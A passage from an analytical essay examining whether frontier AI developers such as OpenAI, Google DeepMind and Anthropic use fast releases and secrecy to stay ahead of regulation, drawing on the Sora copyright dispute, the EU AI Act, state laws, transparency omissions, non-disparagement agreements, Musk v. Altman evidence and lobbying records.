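- **On 3 October,** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a change on his blog. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025) dates the post to that Friday. Copyright owners would get control over the use of their characters, "similar to the opt-in model" that already applied to real people's likenesses, and could share in the revenue.
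- **By 17 October,** OpenAI was pausing videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter objected, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, reported.

The critics are right that OpenAI chose to launch Sora with a default that treated doing nothing as giving permission. A film studio with a legal department could deal with that, but a children's author who had never heard of Sora could not. OpenAI can't have overlooked the issue, because Altman wrote in the blog post *Sora update #1* that the company had "spent a lot of time discussing this before launch".

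OpenAI's motive is less clear. *After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt out* (2025), a post on the AI and copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, suggests that OpenAI staged the controversy for publicity, as it had with earlier launches. According to the headline of Field's report, OpenAI hadn't expected the dispute. It may have expected some complaints and badly underestimated how many. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*, OpenAI's legal chief attributed the company's pace to the industry's, saying that "this entire industry changes every three months". If the blog is right, OpenAI wanted people to argue about Sora and wasn't trying to prevent debate.

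Copyright owners got their way on the default within three days, despite the speed of the launch. But they had advantages that the public usually lacks. Their complaint was specific, because anyone could see that the character in the video was SpongeBob. They also had a legal claim and organisations to press it. The film studios' trade association, for instance, publicly insisted that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility and not theirs. Someone who fears that realistic fake videos will make all video evidence less trustworthy has a vaguer complaint and nobody to sue.

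OpenAI also made the decision itself. No court or legislature ordered the change, and Altman told readers to expect "a very high rate of change from us". His post discussed which characters would appear in new videos but didn't mention what OpenAI had trained the model on, a subject on which the company had scored very poorly in the transparency index. The company gave up an unpopular default, offered to share the revenue, and kept the product running, which resembles what Zuboff calls adaptation and redirection.

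### Which laws got through

Several laws on frontier AI already exist, so speed and secrecy have not prevented public decisions altogether. These laws cover some things much better than others.

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of a technology overtaking a law. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. ChatGPT arrived unexpectedly 19 months later and had no single use, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models in the middle of their negotiations. This took time and a good deal of redrafting, but the decision remained theirs, and the finished Act is dated 13 June 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out.

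The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. In the meantime, people who lose out because of faulty hiring software will have less protection than they would have had under the original timetable. But the delay is weak evidence that frontier developers moved faster than the law, because the duties concern particular uses of AI, not the training of frontier models, and the EU's own legislators chose to wait. The high-risk categories also drew objections unrelated to speed. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a field such as insurance includes both life-changing decisions and harmless jobs like reading scanned text, so calling the whole field high-risk may be a mistake.

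In the United States, Congress has done much less. In a follow-up essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both optimists and pessimists about AI support, such as transparency and audits. They blame the veto points and procedures that American government has accumulated over decades. Congress struggles to legislate even on slow-moving subjects, so it would probably have struggled with AI however fast the technology developed, and its inaction is poor evidence for the critics' argument.

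Some states have acted instead. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one in September 2025. That law makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, despite lobbying by parts of the industry. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

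California's law does something about secrecy but almost nothing about pace, so passing it only partly counts as the public deciding. The law doesn't require anyone's permission to build or release a model, and a developer that publishes its framework and reports its incidents can release models as often as it likes. I think the most critics can fairly claim from the legislative record is that the public has acted late and mostly settled for information, not that anyone has shut it out.

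### What worried people want

Polls might show whether people have got used to AI in the way Zuboff's theory predicts. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) cites a 2025 Heartland survey in which 72 percent of US adults said they had concerns about AI, including privacy, cybersecurity, racial and gender bias, and a lack of transparency. Brookings adds that Republicans and Democrats disagree less about technology than about most other subjects.

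More than two years after ChatGPT's release, then, familiarity with AI hadn't reassured most people. The figure is much weaker evidence that they want new laws. Brookings doesn't give the question's wording or the number of respondents, and someone can worry about AI while trusting regulators even less. We would learn more by asking whether people would accept slower progress in return for a specific safeguard than by asking about their concern in general.

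### Is there still plenty of time?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the premise that models move too fast for the law, because they don't think the release of a model is the event that matters. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Invention may be rapid, but adoption usually takes decades. Electricity brought factory owners little benefit for nearly 40 years after the first central generating station, because they had to redesign their factories around it.

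Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Organisations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

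Hospitals have good reason for caution. The software company Epic sold them a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew. Failures like this slow adoption, and regulators learn from them what to look for. Regulators can respond to new dangers as they appear, as they did when they introduced new curbs on trading after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

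This reply is strong where harm depends on institutions adopting AI, but much weaker for deliberate misuse. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They also think that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Their remedy is resilience, meaning preparing hospitals, power grids and other targets to withstand attacks, and they admit that the US government hasn't done nearly enough of it.

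Their figures weaken the "too big to ban" argument less than they seem to. If people use AI for only a few minutes a day, a government could withdraw a product without much economic harm, but forty percent of adults is still a very large number of potential petitioners. Uber's political strength came from how many people had the app on their phones, and most of them probably spent very little of the week in a taxi.

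Narayanan and Kapoor also don't claim that slow adoption makes regulation unnecessary. According to a Jotwell review of their essay, their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. This qualification matters because Sora's users caused trouble within a few days.

### When haste backfires

Speed might also provoke the rules that a developer hoped to avoid. Brookings describes a pattern that recurred with cars, television and the internet, in which enthusiasts promote a new technology, problems accumulate, and the public eventually demands that the government step in. On this view, a company that releases products before testing them properly gives its opponents examples of such problems, as OpenAI did when it gave the film studios several in three days.

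The pattern depends on visible harm, so speed alone may not set it off. Most voters probably wouldn't react to a series of quick releases that caused no obvious trouble. Secrecy could also delay the reaction, since people can't get angry about an incident they never hear of. And a reaction to harm comes after the harm, in the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is harder to change. The car is a discouraging precedent, because many polluting cars were on the road before governments acted.

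A developer that rushed to escape regulation would need millions of people to rely on its product before anything went badly wrong. Those users might then defend it, as Uber's passengers defended Uber. If a scandal came first, the developer would face angry legislators with few loyal customers to help. No developer can reliably control which comes first, especially when it can't fully predict how its own model will behave. Rushing would therefore be a risky way to avoid regulation, but that doesn't prove that nobody has tried it.

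## Why do developers withhold information about their models?

Secrecy and speed have different causes. A developer saves almost no time by leaving its model's size out of a report, and it could release models every month or every two years, with or without full documentation. Speed does sometimes delay disclosure, as when a company launches a model before finishing the system card, but that delay ends when the card comes out.

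There are at least five possible explanations for why developers withhold some information about their models long-term. Each predicts that developers would hide specific information from specific people and could publish the rest.

| Explanation | What a developer would hide | From whom | What it could still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from rivals | Training methods, model design, data mixture, computing power | Other developers | Failed safety tests, incidents |
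| Copyright lawsuits | Where the training data came from | Authors, publishers and their lawyers | Anything unrelated to data |
| Prevention of misuse and theft | Model weights, ways round safeguards, methods for building a dangerous model | Criminals, hostile states, careless developers | Energy and usage figures, and the rest to vetted auditors |
| Avoidance of criticism | Failed tests, incidents, weak results, complaints by staff | The public, press, customers and legislators | Technical details that embarrass nobody |
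| Ignorance | Nothing on purpose | Nobody, since insiders don't know either | The fact that it doesn't know |

Many omissions have several possible explanations. For example, a developer that doesn't name its data sources withholds both training details that rivals could copy and evidence that publishers could use in court. Private documents help show which explanation applies, and so do omissions that only one or two explanations fit.

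### OpenAI planned to become less open

On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI was founded, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. Elon Musk, another co-founder, replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange while Musk was suing the company.

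A longer version on the website Internal Tech Emails includes Sutskever's reason, which was the risk of misuse. He was responding to a blog post about whether AI should be open, which Demis Hassabis, then head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, had brought up in the same thread. The post discussed a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. Sutskever wrote privately that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

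He also thought that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", according to VentureBeat. So OpenAI's early openness was also partly a tactic to attract researchers who wanted to publish.

By Elster's standard, this email is better evidence than a press release, because Sutskever was writing to colleagues. It shows that, years before OpenAI had a product, at least one founder intended it to become secretive. But he wanted to keep the science from reckless builders of AI, not from voters or legislators. OpenAI chose to publish the email in its own defence, so it may not be typical of what its founders wrote.

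OpenAI then did roughly what Sutskever had described. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights, and its second, GPT-2, in stages, starting with a smaller, less capable version. From GPT-3 onwards, it kept the weights and training procedures secret. Sutskever later predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Others pointed out that the secrecy began when the models became worth money. Both accounts fit the timing, since a more capable model is more dangerous if misused and more profitable.

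### What OpenAI left out about GPT-4

By 2023, OpenAI was publicly citing competition as a reason for withholding information. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 is a transformer (the standard design for language models) trained on public and licensed data, then refined using human feedback. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", the report gives no further details about the model's size and design, the hardware, the computing power, how the dataset was built or the training method.

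A chart in the GPT-4 Technical Report shows how carefully OpenAI chose what to disclose. OpenAI wanted to show that it had used much smaller models, some trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power, to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would learn. The chart gives computing power as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can check the prediction without learning how much computing power GPT-4 took.

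A rival could use everything on OpenAI's list of omissions. Safety explains some of the omissions better than others. Knowing the number of chips wouldn't help someone get dangerous instructions from a chatbot, though it might help someone build a similar model, which was Sutskever's worry. OpenAI didn't say which reason applied to which omission. It did publish a long system card about GPT-4's risks alongside the report, and it planned to show further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how much to disclose. It would have had less reason to do either if its main aim had been to avoid criticism.

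### DeepMind's six-month wait

Google had particular reason to regret publishing *Attention Is All You Need*, its researchers' paper explaining how transformers work. As Semafor recounted in 2024, the paper greatly helped OpenAI develop its GPT models. Google was slow to profit from the invention.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, summarises the new rules as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve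 its teams' ability to contribute.

A six-month embargo on a paper makes much more sense as protection from rivals than as protection from misuse. At the recent rate, three or four new models would take the lead in that time, and a technique loses much of its commercial value as competitors find their own. But a paper that would help a criminal would usually still do so six months later.

But the scientists also said that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. An embargo on techniques doesn't explain this, because competitors can't copy a weakness, though they could mention it in their sales pitches. DeepMind reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. That spared a rival embarrassment, so DeepMind may have wanted to avoid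 a public quarrel in which OpenAI publicized weaknesses in Google's models.

These rules may have led some researchers to leave DeepMind, as Sutskever would have expected. Nolan reports that, according to the data company Zeki, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers suggest that the tighter publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The rules were probably not the main cause, because 25 percent of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI, and someone who cared mostly about publishing freely would be unlikely to choose OpenAI. Current and former staff also mentioned low morale and competitors' cash and shares.

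### Practice in 2026

Secrecy about methods is now normal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard, test and deploy most advanced models. Outsiders know least about systems that companies use only internally. According to the report, developers sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but this makes independent study harder. In June, The Information reported that frontier companies were publishing less research.

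*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined 11 years of papers from five leading conferences and suggested that industry may have become more reluctant to publish work close to applications. Counts of conference papers can't show the size of any such increase in reluctance, because they leave out papers that companies never submit.

Some developers try to keep publishing safety research while withholding other research. In 2024, Anthropic said that it was still committed to publishing all of its safety research, according to Semafor. A company that mainly wants to protect its methods would be expected to do this. At an international summit that year, Google also promised to report its models' capabilities and risk assessments publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out three weeks after the model and was a simplified, six-page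 document. Haste could explain the delay, but it explains the thin card less well, since the team had three extra weeks to write it. Protecting methods doesn't explain the thin card well either, since OpenAI would have learned little from a risk assessment about how to build a better model.

### Whose books and articles

Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage developers from being open about their training data. These lawsuits can be expensive. Anthropic settled one, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Developers are unlikely to confirm that they withhold their sources for fear of being sued, because saying so would make them sound as if they had done something wrong. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect.

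Secrecy is most useful to a company when it covers material the company copied without permission. It mainly protects the company from people who haven't yet sued, because a court can order the company to hand over records once a case is under way.

IBM was the only one of the 13 companies in the transparency index to disclose its licensed data sources, despite many press reports of deals between AI companies and data owners. Licensed data should be safer to name, because the developer has paid the owner for it. But the contracts may require confidentiality, or a developer may not want the next publisher to know what it paid the last one. Copyright could still be a factor, since a complete list of licensed publishers would also reveal which publishers had no deal.

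Protection from rivals is a better explanation than copyright for withholding other facts about data. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed neither the size of their training data nor its mix of languages and subjects. Knowing that a tenth of a dataset is in Spanish wouldn't give a publisher grounds to sue, but a rival might learn something from the exact mixture.

### When developers don't know either

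Some opacity comes from the nature of the models, and it may get worse. In July 2025, 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, warned that they could lose the ability to understand advanced reasoning models. Nolan (2025) reported that they wanted more research on "chain of thought", the intermediate steps that such a model writes out before it answers, because these steps give a rare view of how it reaches a decision. OpenAI had acknowledged in the GPT-4 report that some capabilities were still hard to predict before training.

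Ignorance of this sort doesn't explain why OpenAI left out GPT-4's size or the hardware it used. Its engineers must have known both.

A developer may not know other things, such as what its business customers do with a model. This can excuse leaving out a figure, but not failing to acknowledge the gap, because a developer can still say that it doesn't know, as IBM and Writer did in the transparency index.

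Companies also have some choice about what they know. If nobody at a company counts how often its safeguards fail, the company has no embarrassing number to publish. When companies don't publish figures on the overlap between training data and tests, outsiders can't tell which of them measured it.

### What former OpenAI staff couldn't say

The best evidence that a developer used secrecy to avoid criticism is an agreement OpenAI expected departing employees to sign, rather than anything it withheld about its models. Vox reported in May 2024 that the agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this was probably worth millions of dollars.

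At least some of them signed because of the threat. Jacob Hilton wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", according to The Decoder. Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and told Vox about the terms.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the Vox report. It told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner, NBC Los Angeles reported. OpenAI also promised to remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from existing ones. Quartz quotes an exception for cases where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. That may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*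 (2024) referred to a majority of past employees rather than all of them.

Who had approved the terms remained in dispute. Senior executives said they hadn't known about the provisions for taking back equity, but Gizmodo noted that Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had reportedly signed some of the documents Vox obtained. Executives can sign a document without reading every clause, so the signatures don't show whether the two men knew about the provisions. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of company practices and took part in them, Fortune (2025) reported. This is an allegation, and Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor.

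The need to protect technology from rivals doesn't explain why these agreements banned criticism or why they were kept secret. An ordinary confidentiality clause is enough to forbid a former engineer from telling Google how OpenAI trains its models. A ban on criticism also covers remarks such as "the managers cut the safety tests short", which Google couldn't use to build anything, and hiding the agreement itself protected no technology.

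That leaves open what kind of criticism OpenAI feared. A company may want to avoid bad press, disputes with former staff or trouble recruiting without thinking about legislation. These outlets report nothing in the leaked documents about keeping legislators uninformed. But the people OpenAI silenced included safety researchers, whose evidence legislators would particularly want to hear, so the agreements could limit public deliberation whatever their purpose.

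Even after the reversal, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024 saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. Readers of the letter couldn't tell whether the agreements prevented the signatories from giving more or they had little more to tell.

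### Figures that would hardly help a rival

Most frontier developers withhold more than the information competitors could use. They publish little about their training methods, but they also publish few figures on energy, usage and harm.

A competitor who knew how much electricity a training run used, and which chips it ran on, could estimate how much computing power went into the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may deliberately conceal their computing power because they regard it as a central competitive advantage. AI21 Labs published an energy estimate of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours for an earlier model but gave no figure for its newer one.

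Still, a company could publish its total energy use for AI over a year without exposing any single model. Meta disclosed that training Llama 4 emitted an estimated 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which suggests that a large developer can publish a figure even for one model without serious harm. Ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, disclosed none of the main environmental information. Some companies publish the environmental impact of an average question to a chatbot, but this is little help in estimating the total unless they also publish the number of questions.

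No company in the index gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Rivals would like to know a developer's biggest customers, and investors might react badly to a disappointing usage total. Both groups would gain less from learning what proportion of users ask for medical advice. Anthropic was competing with OpenAI when it published findings from a million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people use its models for, so competition doesn't rule out this kind of disclosure.

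Of the information developers withhold, figures on harm would help rivals least. OpenAI couldn't improve its next model by learning how many accounts Google had suspended for attempted fraud. A better explanation for withholding these figures is that they could encourage a lawsuit or a hostile headline. The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep the details of an attack secret, but it rarely justifies hiding how many attacks there were.

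Developers sometimes give security as their reason for withholding information. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google justified some omissions this way. Yet both companies described their measures against theft of model weights well enough to earn the index's point for doing so, so they evidently considered a general description safe even on this subject. Among the companies that refused to take part in the index, one said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company focused on business customers, although the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

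Differences between close competitors also suggest that competition isn't the only reason developers withhold information. Anthropic disclosed all but two of the index items that OpenAI did, and many that OpenAI didn't. The two companies face many of the same rivals and similar lawsuits, so much of the difference probably comes from what each chose to publish. Wan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the industry generally, arguing that nothing forces companies to disclose much or prevents them from disclosing nearly everything. They suspect that the big developers want to avoid a conspicuously bad score but see little benefit in a very good one.

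Developers may withhold some information only to save effort. Collecting figures on harm takes staff time, lawyers have to check them, and few customers cancel a subscription because a company didn't publish them. Withholding the figures would then be a choice, but not part of a plan to keep the public ignorant.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that drug companies keep the chemical steps for making a drug secret but publish their trial protocols, analysis plans and data on adverse events. The paper proposes that AI developers likewise publish the evidence behind their safety claims, with the strictest duties for claims that inform decisions about deployment or regulation. Some evidence about a model's safeguards could help an attacker in a way that a list of side effects usually can't, but a developer could show that evidence only to vetted testers.

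## What do developers' statements and political conduct show about intent?

Some of OpenAI's founders wrote frankly to each other about secrecy. The frankest remark about speed is older and wasn't about AI. In September 2011, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, testified before the US Senate's antitrust subcommittee. About a week later, he told The Washington Post that high-tech companies run three times faster than normal businesses and government runs three times slower, which leaves a gap of nine times. Schmidt credited this formula to Andy Grove, the former head of the chipmaker Intel, and said it matched his own experience. He concluded that one should make sure government doesn't get in the way and slow things down.

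The campaign group Consumer Watchdog wrote to Schmidt in protest and asked the subcommittee's chairman to recall him. It complained that he had been far more reverential to the senators than to the newspaper. It also listed three cases in which it thought Google had moved too fast: its Street View cars had collected data from private Wi-Fi networks, it had sold advertising to illegal drug sellers, and it had tried to settle a lawsuit on terms that would have given it a huge digital library. The government was able to act in at least two of these cases. Google paid half a billion dollars over the drug advertisements, and the courts and the Justice Department stopped the library deal.

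Schmidt comes closest to the benefit claim, because he knew that speed gave companies an advantage over government and wanted to preserve it, whereas Grove's formula only describes the difference in speed. Neither man recommended moving fast in order to stop the public from deciding, and neither was talking about today's AI developers. Schmidt's remark shows that a powerful technology executive could hold this attitude and state it openly, but it is little evidence of what anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted in 2026.

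A company that wants to stay ahead of the government can speed itself up or slow the government down. Slowing the government down leaves more evidence, because lobbyists have to register and political committees have to report their donors.

### The exhibits in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, and he accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business without telling him. The evidence of what OpenAI's leaders had said in private included emails, text messages and entries from Brockman's diary.

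Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes emails between OpenAI's founders, and in none of them does anyone propose timing a release to get ahead of regulation. Some of the earliest suggest that the founders wanted regulation and checks on releases. In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman sent Musk a five-part plan for the laboratory that mentioned a "regulation letter", apparently a public call for governments to regulate AI. Musk answered, "Agree on all." That October, Altman suggested a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November, according to an email that OpenAI has published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

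Altman risked very little when he made these promises. OpenAI had no product, no customers and no investors expecting a return, so any regulation he called for would have restricted other companies first. But the emails were private, so writing them gained him nothing with senators.

When OpenAI's founders discussed speed, they compared themselves with Google. Musk worried in December 2016 that Google's DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, lacked urgency. In January 2018 he told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, agreed and added that continuing to publish research might only help Google, which could easily copy it. The founders discussed governments in other contexts. In July 2017, Musk warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work,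 and Brockman sketched a plan for OpenAI to become partly a business and eventually a government project, at a date he marked "when: ??". If Brockman expected OpenAI to become a government project, he was probably not planning to escape the state.

The lack of an incriminating email doesn't prove much. Musk's claims concerned a charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment, so his lawyers had little reason to search for memos about legislation. The emails above also date from years before OpenAI had a model that legislators wanted to regulate. The Bloomberg Law column *Musk v. Altman Boils Down to Believability* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" on any subject in the first two weeks of testimony. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide why OpenAI releases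 models when it does.

The testimony about internal oversight is more awkward for OpenAI. Helen Toner, a former director, told the court in a recorded deposition that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She said she was used to the board not being informed. Seven years earlier, Altman had wanted dangerous releases to require the board's consent. A board can't judge whether a product needs its consent if it doesn't know the product is coming, though OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT, which it introduced as a research preview, was nowhere near dangerous enough to need it.

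Toner had helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, so she isn't a neutral witness. But Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported that other former insiders also said they had raised concerns about how the company handled safety. Their evidence suggests that OpenAI's managers were comfortable making release decisions without their own overseers. It doesn't show that the managers hurried because of those overseers, and it doesn't directly concern legislators.

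### What seventeen policy experts saw

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most systematic study of the industry's political conduct. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly Americans and a few Europeans. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of ways an industry can influence policy and picked the ones that mattered most in AI.

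Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider, came up in fifteen interviews. For example, companies told officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or offered their own voluntary safety policies as the starting point for any law. Thirteen interviews covered ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Ten covered influence over academics, often through funding, and nine covered "information management", or controlling what officials know.

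That last category bears directly on whether secrecy is a strategy. The examples included how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models, and companies' silence about their training data. One interviewee feared that developers might answer officials' questions slowly or incompletely. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details because they will always have more of the numbers, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

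The interviewees were close to the policy process but watched the companies from outside. They could see that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 and that officials were worse informed as a result, but not whether OpenAI had intended that effect or only accepted it as a consequence of keeping secrets from Google. The table of mechanisms may also have prompted some of the answers, since it introduced the term "information management" before interviewees had brought up the subject.

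Very few interviewees described speed and secrecy as a deliberate strategy. An economist at a think tank said AI companies might copy Uber by disrupting first, so that the authorities would have to legalise what they were doing afterwards. A European interviewee suspected some companies of deliberately delaying the bodies that write technical standards, which was the study's only mention of procedural obstruction. Flooding officials with more information than they could read also came up only once.

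Wei and colleagues also distinguish influence from capture. They consider a policy captured only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence, so a company can lobby hard without capturing policy. Most interviewees thought that US policy on general-purpose AI had not been captured, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. Most feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them dismissed the idea, arguing that legal barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

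This weakens the charge that developers who ask for rules want to shut out smaller rivals. The study also questions whether some of the companies that allege regulatory capture are sincere, because a company that wants no rules can call every rule a plot by its competitors.

### Europe, in public and in private

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry employed 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with the industry. OpenAI was still a small spender by Washington's standards, reporting $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2024.

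Companies' requests to governments are more revealing than their spending. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a paper on the draft AI Act. Time magazine obtained it and published its contents in June 2023. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes, and asked for changes that would spare general-purpose models from the strictest duties. In May 2023, before the paper became public, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured a licensing agency for the most capable models. A week later he said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the Act, and two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

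By Elster's test, the private paper deserves more weight than the public testimony. Wei and colleagues likewise say that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. The two positions don't quite contradict each other here. GPT-3 was a weak model that often wrote nonsense, and Altman could honestly have thought that it needed no special rules but that a far more capable successor would need a licence. But Europe was writing a law while the Senate was only holding a hearing, and OpenAI worked to make that law less burdensome.

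Cédric O, a co-founder of the developer Mistral, also lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the Act's requirements. He had earlier criticized the technology industry while serving as France's minister for digital affairs. Companies can leave opposition to their trade associations. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company's friendly statement about a bill is therefore weak evidence that it supports the bill if its association is working to defeat it.

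### The campaign against state laws

In the United States, the dispute over AI regulation moved to the states. OpenAI opposed California's strict safety bill in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation and that Congress should set the rules. In March 2025, it proposed to the White House relief from state AI laws for companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government.

Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for several large technology companies, including Google and Meta, urged the Senate to keep the ban. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump returned to the idea in December, when he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

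The House bill would have blocked state rules without creating national ones, so a decade could have passed with neither. Supporters of the ban reasonably complained that a developer selling one model everywhere might have to satisfy fifty legislatures with fifty definitions of a frontier model, and that a single national law would be simpler for everybody. But a company that objected only to inconsistent state rules would have asked for national rules first, or at least at the same time.

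The ban is the strongest evidence for the benefit claim, because it would have put Grove's gap into law by keeping legislators from acting while developers continued their work. It doesn't show that developers chose their pace with that benefit in mind, because a company that built models quickly for purely commercial reasons would have had the same interest in the ban once the models existed.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, announced in 2023 that it would support like-minded candidates and oppose those hostile to advanced technology. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025, the firm and Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new network of political committees that started with more than $100 million. Its first announced target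 was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI bill and was running for Congress. Meta put $20 million into a separate committee for California.

Bores's bill mainly concerned safety plans and incident reports, but the version that the legislature had passed also barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The committee's backers may therefore have objected to the limit on releases as well as to the disclosure. Either way, the attack on Bores could easily discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills. But the donors don't all represent developers. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor, and Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave as an individual, so his donation is only indirect evidence about the company. Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action,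 a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

### Anthropic asks for rules

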